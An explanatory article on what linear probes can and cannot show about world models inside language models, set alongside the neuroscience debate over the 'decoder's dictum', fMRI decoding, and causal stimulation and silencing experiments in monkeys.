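# What linear probes can show about internal world models, and what they cannot

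## What are linear probes and world models?

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict a fact from the internal activity of a neural network. For example, a probe might predict a city's latitude from the numbers that a language model computes while it processes the city's name. Neuroscientists first used the technique on brain recordings, and several groups applied it to artificial networks around 2016, as Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) recount in *Probing artificial neural networks*. Probes now supply much of the evidence in a long dispute about language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Some researchers think these models succeed by exploiting surface patterns in words. Others think that training also gives them "world models", or internal models of the things the words describe. A probe that recovers latitude from a language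 model seems to support the second view. How strongly it does so depends on what the probe measures and on what "world model" means, and people use that term in several incompatible ways.

### Activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. The vector at one layer and one token position is an *activation*.

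Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the *residual stream*. It is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and it has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each layer takes its input from the stream by a linear operation and adds its output back. That output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, so an activation from the middle of the network is a mixture of many things, and later layers may use only some of them.

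### How a probe works

The whole of a linear probe is one formula:

prediction = W·a + b

Here *a* is the activation, *W* contains one weight per entry of *a* for each quantity the probe predicts, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to bring the predictions close to the right answers on a set of labelled examples, without changing the network. When the target is a category instead of a number, the formula gives one score per category, and a standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

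In a made-up example, activations have two entries instead of thousands, and training on a few hundred cities has produced the weights 10 and −5 and the constant 20. The researcher then tests the probe on the activations for three cities that she kept out of the training set.

| City | Activation | Prediction | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (4, 1) | 10×4 − 5×1 + 20 = 55 | 60 |
| Mexico City | (1, 2) | 10×1 − 5×2 + 20 = 20 | 19 |
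| Nairobi | (−1, 3) | 10×(−1) − 5×3 + 20 = −5 | −1 |

The probe misses by 5, 1 and 4 degrees, and the squares of these errors add up to 42. Guessing the average of the three latitudes, 26, every time would give squared errors adding up to 1,934. The usual score, R², is 1 − 42/1,934, or about 0.98. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a bad one can score below 0 on new items. If the probe only had to classify each city as north or south of the equator, the score would be *accuracy*, the share of right answers, which here is three out of three.

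Testing on held-out items matters because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training examples. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the latitude experiment for real in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They put 39,585 place names from around the world through Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, and saved the residual stream at the last token of each name. They then fitted W by ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. On held-out names, the probe for the largest model had an R² of 0.91 for latitude and longitude. For places within New York City, the R² was 0.36.

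A probe's score means little on its own. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high or low depends on what one could have scored without the network, for instance by always giving the most common answer.

### Four claims that a good score might support

People draw at least four conclusions from a successful probe:

1. The activations contain information about latitude.
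2. They contain it in a form that a linear reader could use.
3. The network uses it in producing its output.
4. The network has a coherent model of the world, or at least of geography.

Finding that a model's activations contain information about latitude shows little if "contain information" means only that some function, however complicated, could recover the latitude. The input contains the information in that sense too, since anyone with an atlas can get a latitude from the word "Oslo". Later layers compute their activations from earlier ones, and by the data processing inequality, such a computation can lose information about the input but never add any. If later activations Z depend on the input X only through earlier activations Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I measures shared information. Neuroscientists call the resulting trap "decoding from the retina", because a powerful enough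 decoder could identify objects from retinal activity, but nobody concludes from this that the retina recognises objects.

Linear probes are useful for studying the form information takes in a network. Alain and Bengio illustrate the importance of form with a picture of a lion beside the raw computer code for the same lion. The code contains more information, but only the picture would help a person on the savannah in time. They also trained probes on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to predict what each image showed. Probes on the raw input were wrong 99% of the time, while probes near the end of the network were wrong 31% of the time. The network cannot have added information about the image, so it must have rearranged what was there. But this result only shows what a linear probe could extract. Ivanova and colleagues point out that most computations from one layer to the next are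 nonlinear, so a linear probe only approximates how the network itself uses the information. The approximation is reasonable for transformers, since each layer begins with a linear operation on the residual stream, but the network may depend on information the probe misses and ignore information the probe finds.

A probe's score doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Belinkov points out that the probe is a separate classifier, trained after the network has been trained and frozen, so the network's original task plays no part in that step. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks on data in which a property could not help with the task, and probes could still recover the property. Neuroscientists call the inference from decodable to represented the "decoder's dictum", and philosophers of language models have begun to resist it too. Beckmann and Queloz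 (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take up the view that correlation is not enough, and that an internal state represents something only if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour and helps to explain why that behaviour succeeds.

Even if a network uses a variable, it might be unable to combine it with others. For example, a language model could use latitude to answer which of two cities is further north, but be unable to combine it with longitude to get a distance. Gurnee and Tegmark write that a probe's good predictions on held-out data do not imply that the network uses the variable, and that the representations they found do not amount to a "dynamic causal world model".

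*Beyond World Models* (2025) describes the best-known experiment in the area, in which researchers trained a language model on move sequences from the board game Othello and recovered the board from its activations. The paper says this result suggests that the model maintains an internal simulation of game states and transitions. But decoding the board after every move supports only the claim that the activations encode game states. A network could work out each board afresh from the full list of moves, without any internal mechanism that takes a board and a move and returns the next board.

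### A definition that experiments can test

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model in terms of probes, with the aim of making the definition precise enough to check. The definition has the following parts.

Begin with the world, W, which is whatever produces the data. For a robot vacuum cleaner, W is a living room. An *observation function* α turns the world into data X, in this case camera images. The network turns X into outputs Y, the commands to the motors. Now cut the network at some layer. The first half, f₁, takes the data to the activations Z at the cut, and the second half, f₂, takes Z to the output. (In a transformer, Z comprises the activations at all token positions in that layer.)

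A world model is then a simplified state of the world, M, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, that one can reach by two routes. One route, φ, goes directly from the world to M: a person with a tape measure could follow it. The other goes through the camera and the first half of the network, and then applies a probe, g, to the activations. The network contains the world model if the routes agree:

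φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

Both φ and g must be simple. Otherwise one could pick any g, define φ to match its output, and find a world model in anything. For g, "simple" usually means linear, or even the value of a single neuron. Simplicity is harder to define for φ, because concepts such as "living room" have no known formula. Li and colleagues therefore use functions that a person can understand, which in practice often means labels from human judges, though they acknowledge that this class is vague. They also expect the equation to hold only approximately in real networks, which allows for a network that relies partly on a world model and partly on shortcuts.

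Whether a system has a world model does not depend on its behaviour. A program that predicted every tic-tac-toe position from a giant look-up table would be perfectly accurate, but Li and colleagues see no use in calling the table a model of the game.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit turned out to track whether the review was favourable. A threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that could use all 4,096 units.

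| Piece | Robot vacuum cleaner | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| World W | a living room | reviewers and their feelings |
| Observation α | a camera | writing and collecting reviews |
| Data X | images | text of the reviews |
| Activations Z | inner state of the controller | values of the 4,096 units |
| Output Y | motor commands | next character |
| Simplified state M | position on a floor plan | the writer's sentiment |
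| Direct route φ | measuring the room | a human label |
| Probe g | a linear map | reading off one unit |

### The added conditions

The bare definition lets in trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude them.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read M straight from the data. This condition avoids crediting the network with something that was already in its input. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography, and Li and colleagues say that Gurnee and Tegmark's result would need more work before it counted as a learned world model. One check is to replace f₁ with a network that has random weights and see whether a probe still succeeds. Alain and Bengio had earlier found that, on handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%.

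The sentiment neuron is a less clear case of learning than its fame suggests. Radford and colleagues compare it with an earlier linear classifier that used phrases of up to three words. That classifier reached 91.87% accuracy on the same film reviews, less than half a percentage point below the neuron. So sentiment was almost as easy to read from phrase counts as from the network, though it was presumably much harder to read from the raw bytes the network received. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on which description of the text we take as X, and the definition does not specify one.

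To be *emergent*, a world model must also not be readable from the output by a simple function. If the task is to label sentiment, the network's last layers have to contain sentiment, and finding it there is no discovery. The same goes for a network that classifies handwritten digits and turns out to encode which digit the writer meant. The sentiment neuron does well here, since a single next character says very little about a reviewer's mood. (Many people use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training. Li and colleagues do not mean that.)

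The *causal* condition requires the network to use the world model. Without this condition, Z could have two parts, with the world model in one and f₂ taking its input entirely from the other. Every earlier condition could hold, but the world model would have no effect on the output. Li and colleagues therefore require that some varying aspect of the output, A, be predictable from M, and that changing M inside the network change A accordingly. Radford and colleagues tried this with their neuron by fixing it at 1 or −1 while generating new reviews. The reviews were mostly favourable at 1 and mostly unfavourable at −1, though some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Donnelly and Roegiest that questions the neuron's role in prediction, but consider its results unclear. Researchers have since found sentiment directions in larger language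 models, and *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) combines probes with interventions on such directions to distinguish accessible information from causal effects.

A *causally complete* world model M determines the network's entire output, so one could predict that output from M alone, without the activations. Such a model would fully explain the network and make it possible to fully control it. The sentiment neuron is far from causally complete, because knowing that a reviewer is pleased is not enough to predict the next letter. Li and colleagues think completeness is possible for small networks on artificial tasks, such as adding numbers modulo n, but unlikely ever to be found in ChatGPT.

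Finally, a *local* world model works only for some states of the world. Researchers gave a language model English descriptions of actions in a narrow, fixed setting and found internal states that tracked the results. They did not show that those states mattered when the model processed text about anything else. Li and colleagues speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system. If they are right, we can't draw conclusions about other kinds of text from a probe's success on one kind.

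### Representing a state or simulating a change

All of this concerns the state of the world at one moment. Li and colleagues say they do not require the ability to predict what an action would do, but many researchers think this ability is what makes something a world model.

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas proposed a scale that helps to place the disagreement, and Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* explains it using the solar system. The lowest level is a table of memorised answers. A map comes next and shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where Mercury will be tomorrow. A simulator can show things that have never happened, such as how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. Li and colleagues place their definition at the level of the map.

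Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use the strong sense in *General agents contain world models* and contrast it with the weak one. They define a world model as an approximation, within a stated error, of the environment's transition function P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that the world will move to state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. Knowing where the vacuum cleaner would end up after turning left and driving a metre is knowledge of a transition, whereas knowing that it is beside the sofa is only knowledge of a state. They prove that any agent which is reliable enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, in a finite and fully observable environment, must have such a model, and that one can extract the model from the agent's choices alone. Li and colleagues, who use the weak sense, look for evidence only inside the network.

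The term "world model" is still used in different senses. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, considers it ambiguous and adopts a definition that covers both senses: anything learned that captures the structure, state or dynamics of an environment. Companies use the term even more broadly. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) applies it to renderers, simulators and planners. Research with probes usually uses the weak sense, in which a world model is an internal state that corresponds in a simple way to the state of whatever the data describe. A probe that recovers a board or a latitude is evidence about a world model of that kind. To get evidence about transitions, an experimenter would have to vary the action and check what the network predicts next.

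## Why does decoding brain activity not show what the brain represents?

Neuroscientists have a counterpart to probing called *multivariate pattern analysis* (MVPA), which uses measurements of brain activity instead of a network's activations. Its successes in the early 2000s persuaded many researchers that they could discover what a brain area represents. Critics replied that a decoder can rely on different information than the brain does, and that researchers can't tell from the decoder's accuracy whether the two use the same information.

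### An experiment with gratings

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes with the activity of nearby neurons. It gives one number for each small cube of the brain, called a voxel. Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, used fMRI to test whether brain activity reveals the tilt of the stripes a person is looking at. Four people in a scanner viewed gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) at eight orientations 22.5 degrees apart. Each grating flashed on and off for 16 seconds, and each person saw every orientation at least 20 times.

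For every 16-second trial, Kamitani and Tong averaged the response of each of 400 voxels in V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex. They fitted a linear classifier that used these 400 numbers to score each of the eight orientations and predicted the one with the highest score. On trials left out of the training, its root mean squared error ranged from 17.9 degrees for the best participant to 31.2 for the worst, compared with 52.8 for guessing. For the best participant, a classifier trained on one day's data still worked 31 days later, with an error of 18.9 degrees.

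This was surprising because voxels are coarse. In monkeys, V1 neurons that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns at most half a millimetre wide. The voxels were 3 mm across, so each should contain about equal numbers of neurons for every orientation and respond equally to all of them. Kamitani and Tong suggested that the columns are slightly irregular, which gives each voxel a weak preference, and that the classifier combines hundreds of these preferences. In their simulations, decoding worked poorly when the columns were perfectly regular and well when they varied a little at random.

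Single-neuron recordings in cats and monkeys had already shown that V1 neurons respond to orientation, so the decoding result matched what physiologists knew. Many MVPA studies examine areas where nobody has such independent evidence. Researchers who decode a feature from one of those areas still need an argument that the area represents it.

### The argument for the decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, named this step the *decoder's dictum*: if one can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence that the patterns represent that information. They use "represent" in a fairly undemanding sense. An internal state represents something if it carries information about it and plays its role in the system because of that information. Researchers often leave the reasons for the dictum unstated, so Ritchie and colleagues reconstruct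 them:

1. If a classifier can tell from activity patterns which stimulus a person saw, then information about the stimulus is latent in those patterns.
2. If the brain represents something in a pattern of activity, there must be some way to decode it. Otherwise the pattern would not be a code.
3. A representation is a state that carries information about whatever reliably causes it, in a format that the rest of the system can use.
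4. Linear classifiers resemble the brain's own way of reading its signals.
5. So if a linear classifier can decode something, that is good evidence that the activity represents it.

Being able to decode information from brain activity doesn't imply that the brain represents it, even though it's hard to dispute that every representation can be decoded. Inferring representation from decoding depends on a resemblance between linear classifiers and the brain.

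Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) defend the resemblance between linear decoders and neurons in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, pointing out that a single neuron could plausibly compute a weighted sum of its inputs. A linear decoder therefore shows what one downstream neuron might extract if it received input from the whole population. Some neuroscientists call information *explicit* when it can be decoded linearly, meaning that neurons could decode it in a single step.

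A control analysis by Kamitani and Tong shows why the format matters. They gave their linear method the raw pixels of the gratings instead of brain activity, and it performed poorly. The position of the stripes varied at random, so no weighted sum of pixel brightness could give the orientation. The same method succeeded once the images had passed through nonlinear filters that imitate V1 neurons.

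### Why linear classifiers are "informationally greedy"

Researchers already accept that decoding information from a brain area with a powerful nonlinear classifier doesn't show that the area represents it, because such a classifier could extract almost anything from almost any area. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers have the same fault. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because a classifier will use any difference between conditions that improves its accuracy, and its training doesn't favour the differences that the brain uses.

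Testing a classifier on held-out trials shows whether it has memorised noise, but a classifier can pass this test by using a difference in activity that recurs on every trial and has no function in the brain.

Researchers could decode orientation from V1 for years without agreeing on what information the decoder was using. One possibility is that it used irregularities in how orientation columns are arranged. Another is that V1 neurons slightly favour orientations that radiate from the centre of gaze. Each grating would then produce a different large-scale pattern of activity across V1, and the decoder would need no information from columns. Responses to the edges of the grating could also help. When Kamitani and Tong tried removing the radial pattern from their data, the average error rose only from 22.7 to 26.7 degrees, but later researchers revived the radial-bias explanation.

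In *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013) add that large-scale maps could also come from feedback, for instance when attention spreads along a contour. In *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1*, Alink, Walther and colleagues (2017) found voxels with opposite preferences intermingled within a small patch of V1, and could decode orientation from either set. Large-scale maps therefore can't fully explain orientation decoding.

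The dictum would still fail even if the decoder were using fine-grained information. Kamitani and Tong acknowledged that an uneven supply of blood vessels would give voxels different orientation preferences even if the columns were perfectly regular. In that case, the decoder would identify the orientation correctly, but from a pattern that the measurement had helped to create. Neurons elsewhere in the brain receive signals from V1 neurons and have no access to a scanner's measurements of blood.

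de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016), in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, make a related complaint about anatomy. A successful decoder often combines voxels from all over V1. The next area, V2, samples V1 in small regions, so it is questionable whether any neuron there could form the same combination. They think neuroscientists have confused two receivers of information: the experimenter, who sees every voxel at once, and the rest of the cortex, which doesn't.

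They also describe patients who have maps of the visual field in V1 but do poorly on visual tests. An experimenter can work out from such a map where an object is. A brain-damaged patient known as DF has one, but is severely impaired at judging where objects are in relation to each other. Another patient, AG, has a massive loss of visual field in behavioural tests but qualitatively normal maps. These cases show that an experimenter can find orderly spatial information in the brain of someone who can't make the corresponding judgments, though they don't prove that healthy brains ignore the layout of the map.

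### Replies on behalf of the dictum

Ritchie and colleagues expect scientists to object that nobody believes the dictum, and respond with examples from prominent researchers, including a 2007 paper that defines decoding as "the reading out of representational content from measured activity". Gessell, Geib and De Brigard, in *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, add a list of articles that use MVPA as evidence for the "representations" named in their titles. *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (2026) still uses decoding accuracy to evaluate the "coding" of information, though "coding" may be a weaker claim than "representation".

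Some researchers decode brain activity without inferring what it represents. One group decoded the shape of objects at the edge of a person's vision from the part of V1 that handles the centre of gaze. They took this as evidence that later areas send signals back to V1, and made no claim about what V1 represents.

Motion is a problem for a more promising version of the dictum, which applies only to the areas where decoding works best. That version fits object recognition, since early visual areas contain some information about what kind of object a person sees, but a decoder does much better in the area that specialises in objects. Seymour and colleagues, however, decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+, the area that neuroscientists regard as specialised for motion. Most neurons in V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive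 to motion at all. The difference in accuracy is likely due to a direction-related bias in V1's responses that V5/MT+ lacks, an explanation that Ritchie and colleagues take from a 2014 study. Seymour and colleagues drew no strong conclusion from the difference, because the two areas might just be organised differently.

Poor decoding doesn't show that a representation is absent, either. Dubois and colleagues used fMRI and single-neuron recordings to study the face patches of macaques, which are areas with many face-sensitive neurons. In the patches towards the front of the brain, single neurons carried strong information about whose face the monkey was seeing, but fMRI decoding could recover only the angle of the face, not its identity. This is probably because neurons that prefer different individuals are evenly mixed, so every voxel averages to about the same value. fMRI decoding therefore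 largely measures how neurons are arranged in space.

Finer recordings would remove that problem, and the motion and face cases are arguably criticisms of fMRI more than of decoding. But a decoder could still use information that the brain does not. De-Wit and colleagues argue that even the single-neuron result shows only potential information until someone demonstrates that other areas receive and use it.

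A defender of decoding might therefore ask for a link between the decoded information and behaviour. Williams and colleagues looked for one in 2007, in people sorting shapes into categories. They could decode the category both from early visual cortex and from the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a later area involved in recognising objects. Decoding from early visual cortex worked equally well whether or not the person had answered correctly, but decoding from LOC worked only on correct trials. On incorrect trials, according to de-Wit and colleagues, the LOC decoder often made the same mistake as the person. This suggests that the information in LOC guided the answers and that the information in early visual cortex did not do so directly.

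Ritchie and colleagues accept that this is better evidence, but they don't think it is enough. Activity in V1 predicts whether a person is experiencing certain visual illusions, but they doubt that V1 represents such high-level content. A brain area can carry information that correlates with what the brain uses, but in a format that other areas would have to transform before using it.

This answer is less decisive than the others because it relies on prior knowledge of V1. Ritchie and colleagues also grant that V1's activity in these cases influences the later processing that determines behaviour, so the disagreement is about *what* V1 represents.

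### Which property has the decoder found?

Decoders have trouble with that question even when the activity matters. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, illustrate the difficulty with apples. An experimenter wants to know whether some brain area represents ripeness, but in her sample the ripe apples tend to be red. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she shows 100 apples:

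| | Ripe | Unripe |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 40 | 10 |
| Green | 10 | 40 |

Suppose also that the area responds strongly to red, weakly to green, and not at all to ripeness. A decoder that labels an apple "ripe" whenever the response is strong will be right for 80 apples out of 100.

Decoding approximates what Pohl and colleagues call *sensitivity*, I(s;r)/H(s), where s is the feature of interest, r is the neural response, H(s) is the initial uncertainty about the feature, and I(s;r) is the amount by which the response reduces it. Here the uncertainty is 1 bit and the response removes 0.28 of it, so the sensitivity is 0.28. To correct for colour, n, one holds it fixed and computes the conditional sensitivity, I(s;r|n)/H(s|n). The response is the same for every green apple, so it doesn't help identify the ten ripe ones. It is also the same for every red apple, so the conditional sensitivity is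 0.

This only works for features that the experimenter has thought of. Gessell and colleagues imagine a neuroscientist who decodes whether pictures show living or non-living things, but dies before publishing. A successor finds the scans and the pictures without the labels. She trains a decoder for size, and it succeeds on the same brain patterns because all the living things happen to be small and all the non-living things large. Gessell and colleagues agree that a third neuroscientist could separate the two properties by adding elephants and teaspoons, but some further property might always coincide with the labels.

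Taken that far, the worry applies to almost any brain imaging method, as they concede. A more pressing version comes from real experiments. A 2001 study reported distinct patterns for faces, cats, bottles and other categories in one region of the cortex. Later studies found that patterns in much the same region also varied with the real-world size of objects and with whether they were animate.

A decoder's errors are ambiguous as well. A representation can be wrong, as when a fuel gauge shows petrol in an empty tank. If a decoder labels a cow "non-living", the person's brain may have misrepresented the cow, it may have correctly represented the cow as large, or the decoder may have made a mistake.

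Training adds a further distortion, because a classifier does not use the features its categories share. Gessell and colleagues imagine one that separates cats from dogs by friendliness. It would classify a friendly-looking teddy bear as a dog with high confidence but give no clear answer for a rabbit, even though a rabbit has far more in common with cats and dogs than a teddy bear does.

A mismatch can exist even without a misleading set of stimuli. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. The two schemes differ, but a systematic rule connects them. For example, the last binary digit is 1 whenever the last decimal digit is odd. A successful mapping from decimal features therefore doesn't show that the system stores decimal digits. *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural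 representations* (Popov, Ostarek and Tenison, 2018) reports high prediction accuracy in three such simulations, in which the two schemes differed but were correlated.

### What linear decoding can establish

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, consider a decoder that tells one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. It would work even on signals from the retina, where any two pictures produce different patterns, so its success would reveal almost nothing about the neural code. Adding more pictures doesn't help if the decoder is trained and tested on the same ones.

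The informative test is on images of cats and dogs that were not used to train the decoder. On the retina, the activity patterns for the two categories are so intermixed that a linear decoder should fail. If it succeeds in some later area, the category has become at least partly available to a linear readout there. Researchers can then test the decoder on artificial images that contain only some of the features that distinguish cats from dogs, such as ear shape, to find out which features the area encodes.

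The criticism of the dictum does not refute this result about the format of information. Kriegeskorte and Douglas claim only that a downstream neuron *could* read the information if it received input from enough of the pattern. They define a representation as activity whose function is to convey information to other regions, which then use it to produce successful behaviour, so linear decodability is not enough for representation by that definition. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen acknowledge that calling linearly decodable information an "explicit representation" involves a "tacit assumption" that downstream neurons use it.

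The slogan "the decoder's dictum is false" therefore overstates the disagreement between the two camps. They still disagree about whether linear decoding shows that information is even usable by the brain. The case for usability is stronger with recordings of individual neurons, because other neurons might combine those neurons' signals. With fMRI, it also requires assuming that the voxel patterns correspond to something neurons can receive.

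### Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein's remedy

Ritchie and colleagues want neuroscientists to keep using decoding. They note that people's behaviour certainly depends on how the brain reads its own signals, whereas a classifier's accuracy may not. They propose starting with a psychological model of how people make judgments and testing whether it still predicts behaviour when researchers put measured brain activity into it.

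Many models of what the brain represents treat stimuli as points in a space, where similar stimuli lie close together. Sha and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of pictures of animals and objects, then compared the ratings with the similarity of the brain patterns the pictures produced. In the brain areas that matched the ratings, a single graded scale from less to more animate explained the patterns best, and a sharp division between living and non-living things fitted less well. A two-way classifier could easily miss this graded structure.

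In other studies, Carlson, Ritchie and their colleagues fitted a linear classifier to brain activity and measured how far each pattern fell from the classifier's decision boundary. Signal detection theory, a standard model of perceptual decisions, has a similar boundary, and a natural extension of the theory predicts that people answer faster for stimuli further from it. People did answer faster when their brain patterns lay further from the classifier's boundary.

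Checking whether the arrangement of brain patterns predicts the details of behaviour is a stricter test than checking whether decoding and performance rise and fall together. If the arrangement does predict those details, it is implausible that the information is in a format the brain can't use. Even so, Ritchie and colleagues say these results are only suggestive and do not settle what the brain represents.

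In Pohl and colleagues' apple example, activity from the area that guides the decision to eat an apple might spill over into a neighbouring area. The neighbouring area would then carry information about both the ripeness and the decision, perhaps with the same arrangement of patterns, but influence neither. No purely observational study can rule this out. Pohl and colleagues conclude that whether the brain uses information is a causal question, and that the most valuable evidence comes from changing the activity itself, for instance by stimulating neurons, while keeping the stimulus and task the same.

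## How do neuroscientists test for use, and do their lessons apply to language models?

In the best-known experiments that change neural activity to test for use, monkeys judge motion. More than 90% of the neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), the monkey counterpart of V5/MT+, each respond most strongly to a particular direction, and neighbouring neurons prefer the same direction. An experimenter can therefore change the activity of a small group of neurons with a known preference and predict which way the monkey's judgement should shift if its brain uses them.

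### Stimulating and silencing neurons

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes three experiments that use the same task. A monkey watches a patch of flickering dots. Some of the dots move together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest appear at random places. The monkey reports the direction by looking at one of two lights, and gets a drink if it is right. The task gets harder as fewer dots move together, so the experimenters measure the monkey's sensitivity by the percentage of dots that must move together for it to be right 82% of the time.

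In the first experiment, they damaged MT on one side of the brain with a toxin. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together as before, but only in the half of its visual field that side handles. Its ability to see faint stationary stripes there did not change. MT evidently contributes to judging motion. But Newsome and colleagues point out that MT might merely supply a general drive to another area, which might hold the signals about direction.

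They then recorded from 60 MT neurons during the task and calculated how well an observer could judge the direction from each neuron's responses. For 76% of the neurons, the observer's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. MT therefore carries enough information to explain the monkey's performance, but decoding that information doesn't show that the monkey uses it.

The third experiment tested whether the brain uses that information. On a random half of the trials, the experimenters passed a tiny current through an electrode among neurons with the same preferred direction. If the brain treats activity in those neurons as evidence of motion in that direction, the current should make the monkey report that direction more often. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of those 30 it shifted judgements towards the preferred direction. At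 one site, the shift was as large as if another 20.1% of the dots had moved that way.

The current probably influenced the monkeys' perception of motion rather than their eye movements, because the position of the lights varied widely between sites, and the effect shrank or vanished when the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons covered. In one monkey, stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart, with opposite preferred directions, pushed its judgements in opposite directions. That is much more specific than the effect of a lesion, which can only make performance worse.

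*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared MT with the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which many researchers had linked to decisions. As a monkey watches the dots, the firing of LIP neurons ramps up or down at a rate that depends on the strength of the motion, as if the neurons were adding up the evidence. LIP activity also predicts the monkey's choice. The standard measure is *choice probability*, which is how often one could correctly guess the choice from a single neuron's response when the stimulus gives no help, with 0.5 being chance.

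Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into either MT or LIP. They chose the sites where they had found the most neurons with responses typical of that area.

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the drug | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not statistically significant) |

Silencing LIP, the area that better predicted the monkeys' choices, had no measurable effect on those choices. The drug did work in LIP. Electrodes confirmed that the neurons had stopped firing, and when the monkeys could freely choose between two targets, they chose the one on the affected side less often. Katz and colleagues suggest that the decision signals in LIP may be feedback from elsewhere or a by-product of extensive training.

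Some researchers dispute that LIP is irrelevant. An earlier study had changed monkeys' decisions by stimulating LIP, though Katz and colleagues reply that the current also activates connected areas. They also looked for signs that other areas were taking over from LIP and found none. But *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, a later study of four monkeys, reports that silencing the area does impair decisions and that the brain then compensates. The negative result for LIP is therefore less secure than the positive one. The comparison still shows that we can't rank brain areas' causal importance by how well their activity predicts behaviour. Later work has tried to separate the causal and noncausal parts of the predictive signal. *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* does this by measuring choice probability before and after silencing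 MT or another visual area, V4.

### Information that the animal acts on

Stimulating neurons is difficult, so experimenters need a way to decide which features of the activity to change. In 2017, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues, in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, proposed looking for information about the stimulus that is also read out in behaviour. Showing that activity predicts both the stimulus and the choice is not enough, because it can do so without helping the animal to choose correctly.

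Suppose a monkey must look left after a green light and right after a blue one. Two neurons each fire early for green and late for blue. The part of the brain that makes the choice has no record of when the light came on, so it can only detect which neuron fired first. The times below are invented and are in milliseconds after the light came on.

| Light | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference | Choice |
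|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 9 | 11 | 20 | −2 | left (right answer) |
| Green | 11 | 9 | 20 | 2 | right (wrong answer) |
| Blue | 19 | 21 | 40 | −2 | left (wrong answer) |
| Blue | 21 | 19 | 40 | 2 | right (right answer) |

An experimenter who knows when the light came on can decode its colour perfectly from the sum and the monkey's choice perfectly from the difference. But the difference is unrelated to the colour, so the monkey is right only half the time.

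Panzeri and colleagues call the sensory information that an animal uses to make its choice *intersection information*. Their simplest measure of it is the share of trials on which a decoder identifies the stimulus correctly and the animal also chooses correctly. This share depends on whether the decoder and the animal make mistakes on the same trials. For example, if the decoder is right on 80% of trials, the monkey is right on 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on about 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of trials. If both are right on 72%, the monkey probably relies on something related to what the decoder found. *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant* (Pica, Piasini and colleagues, 2017) develops a version of the measure based on information theory.

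The comparison has to be made trial by trial. Neuroscientists have often compared averages instead, checking whether a decoder's accuracy falls along with the animal's as the task gets harder. Panzeri and colleagues show that the two accuracies can match even if the animal relies on a signal other than the decoded one, because a weaker stimulus makes every signal less reliable.

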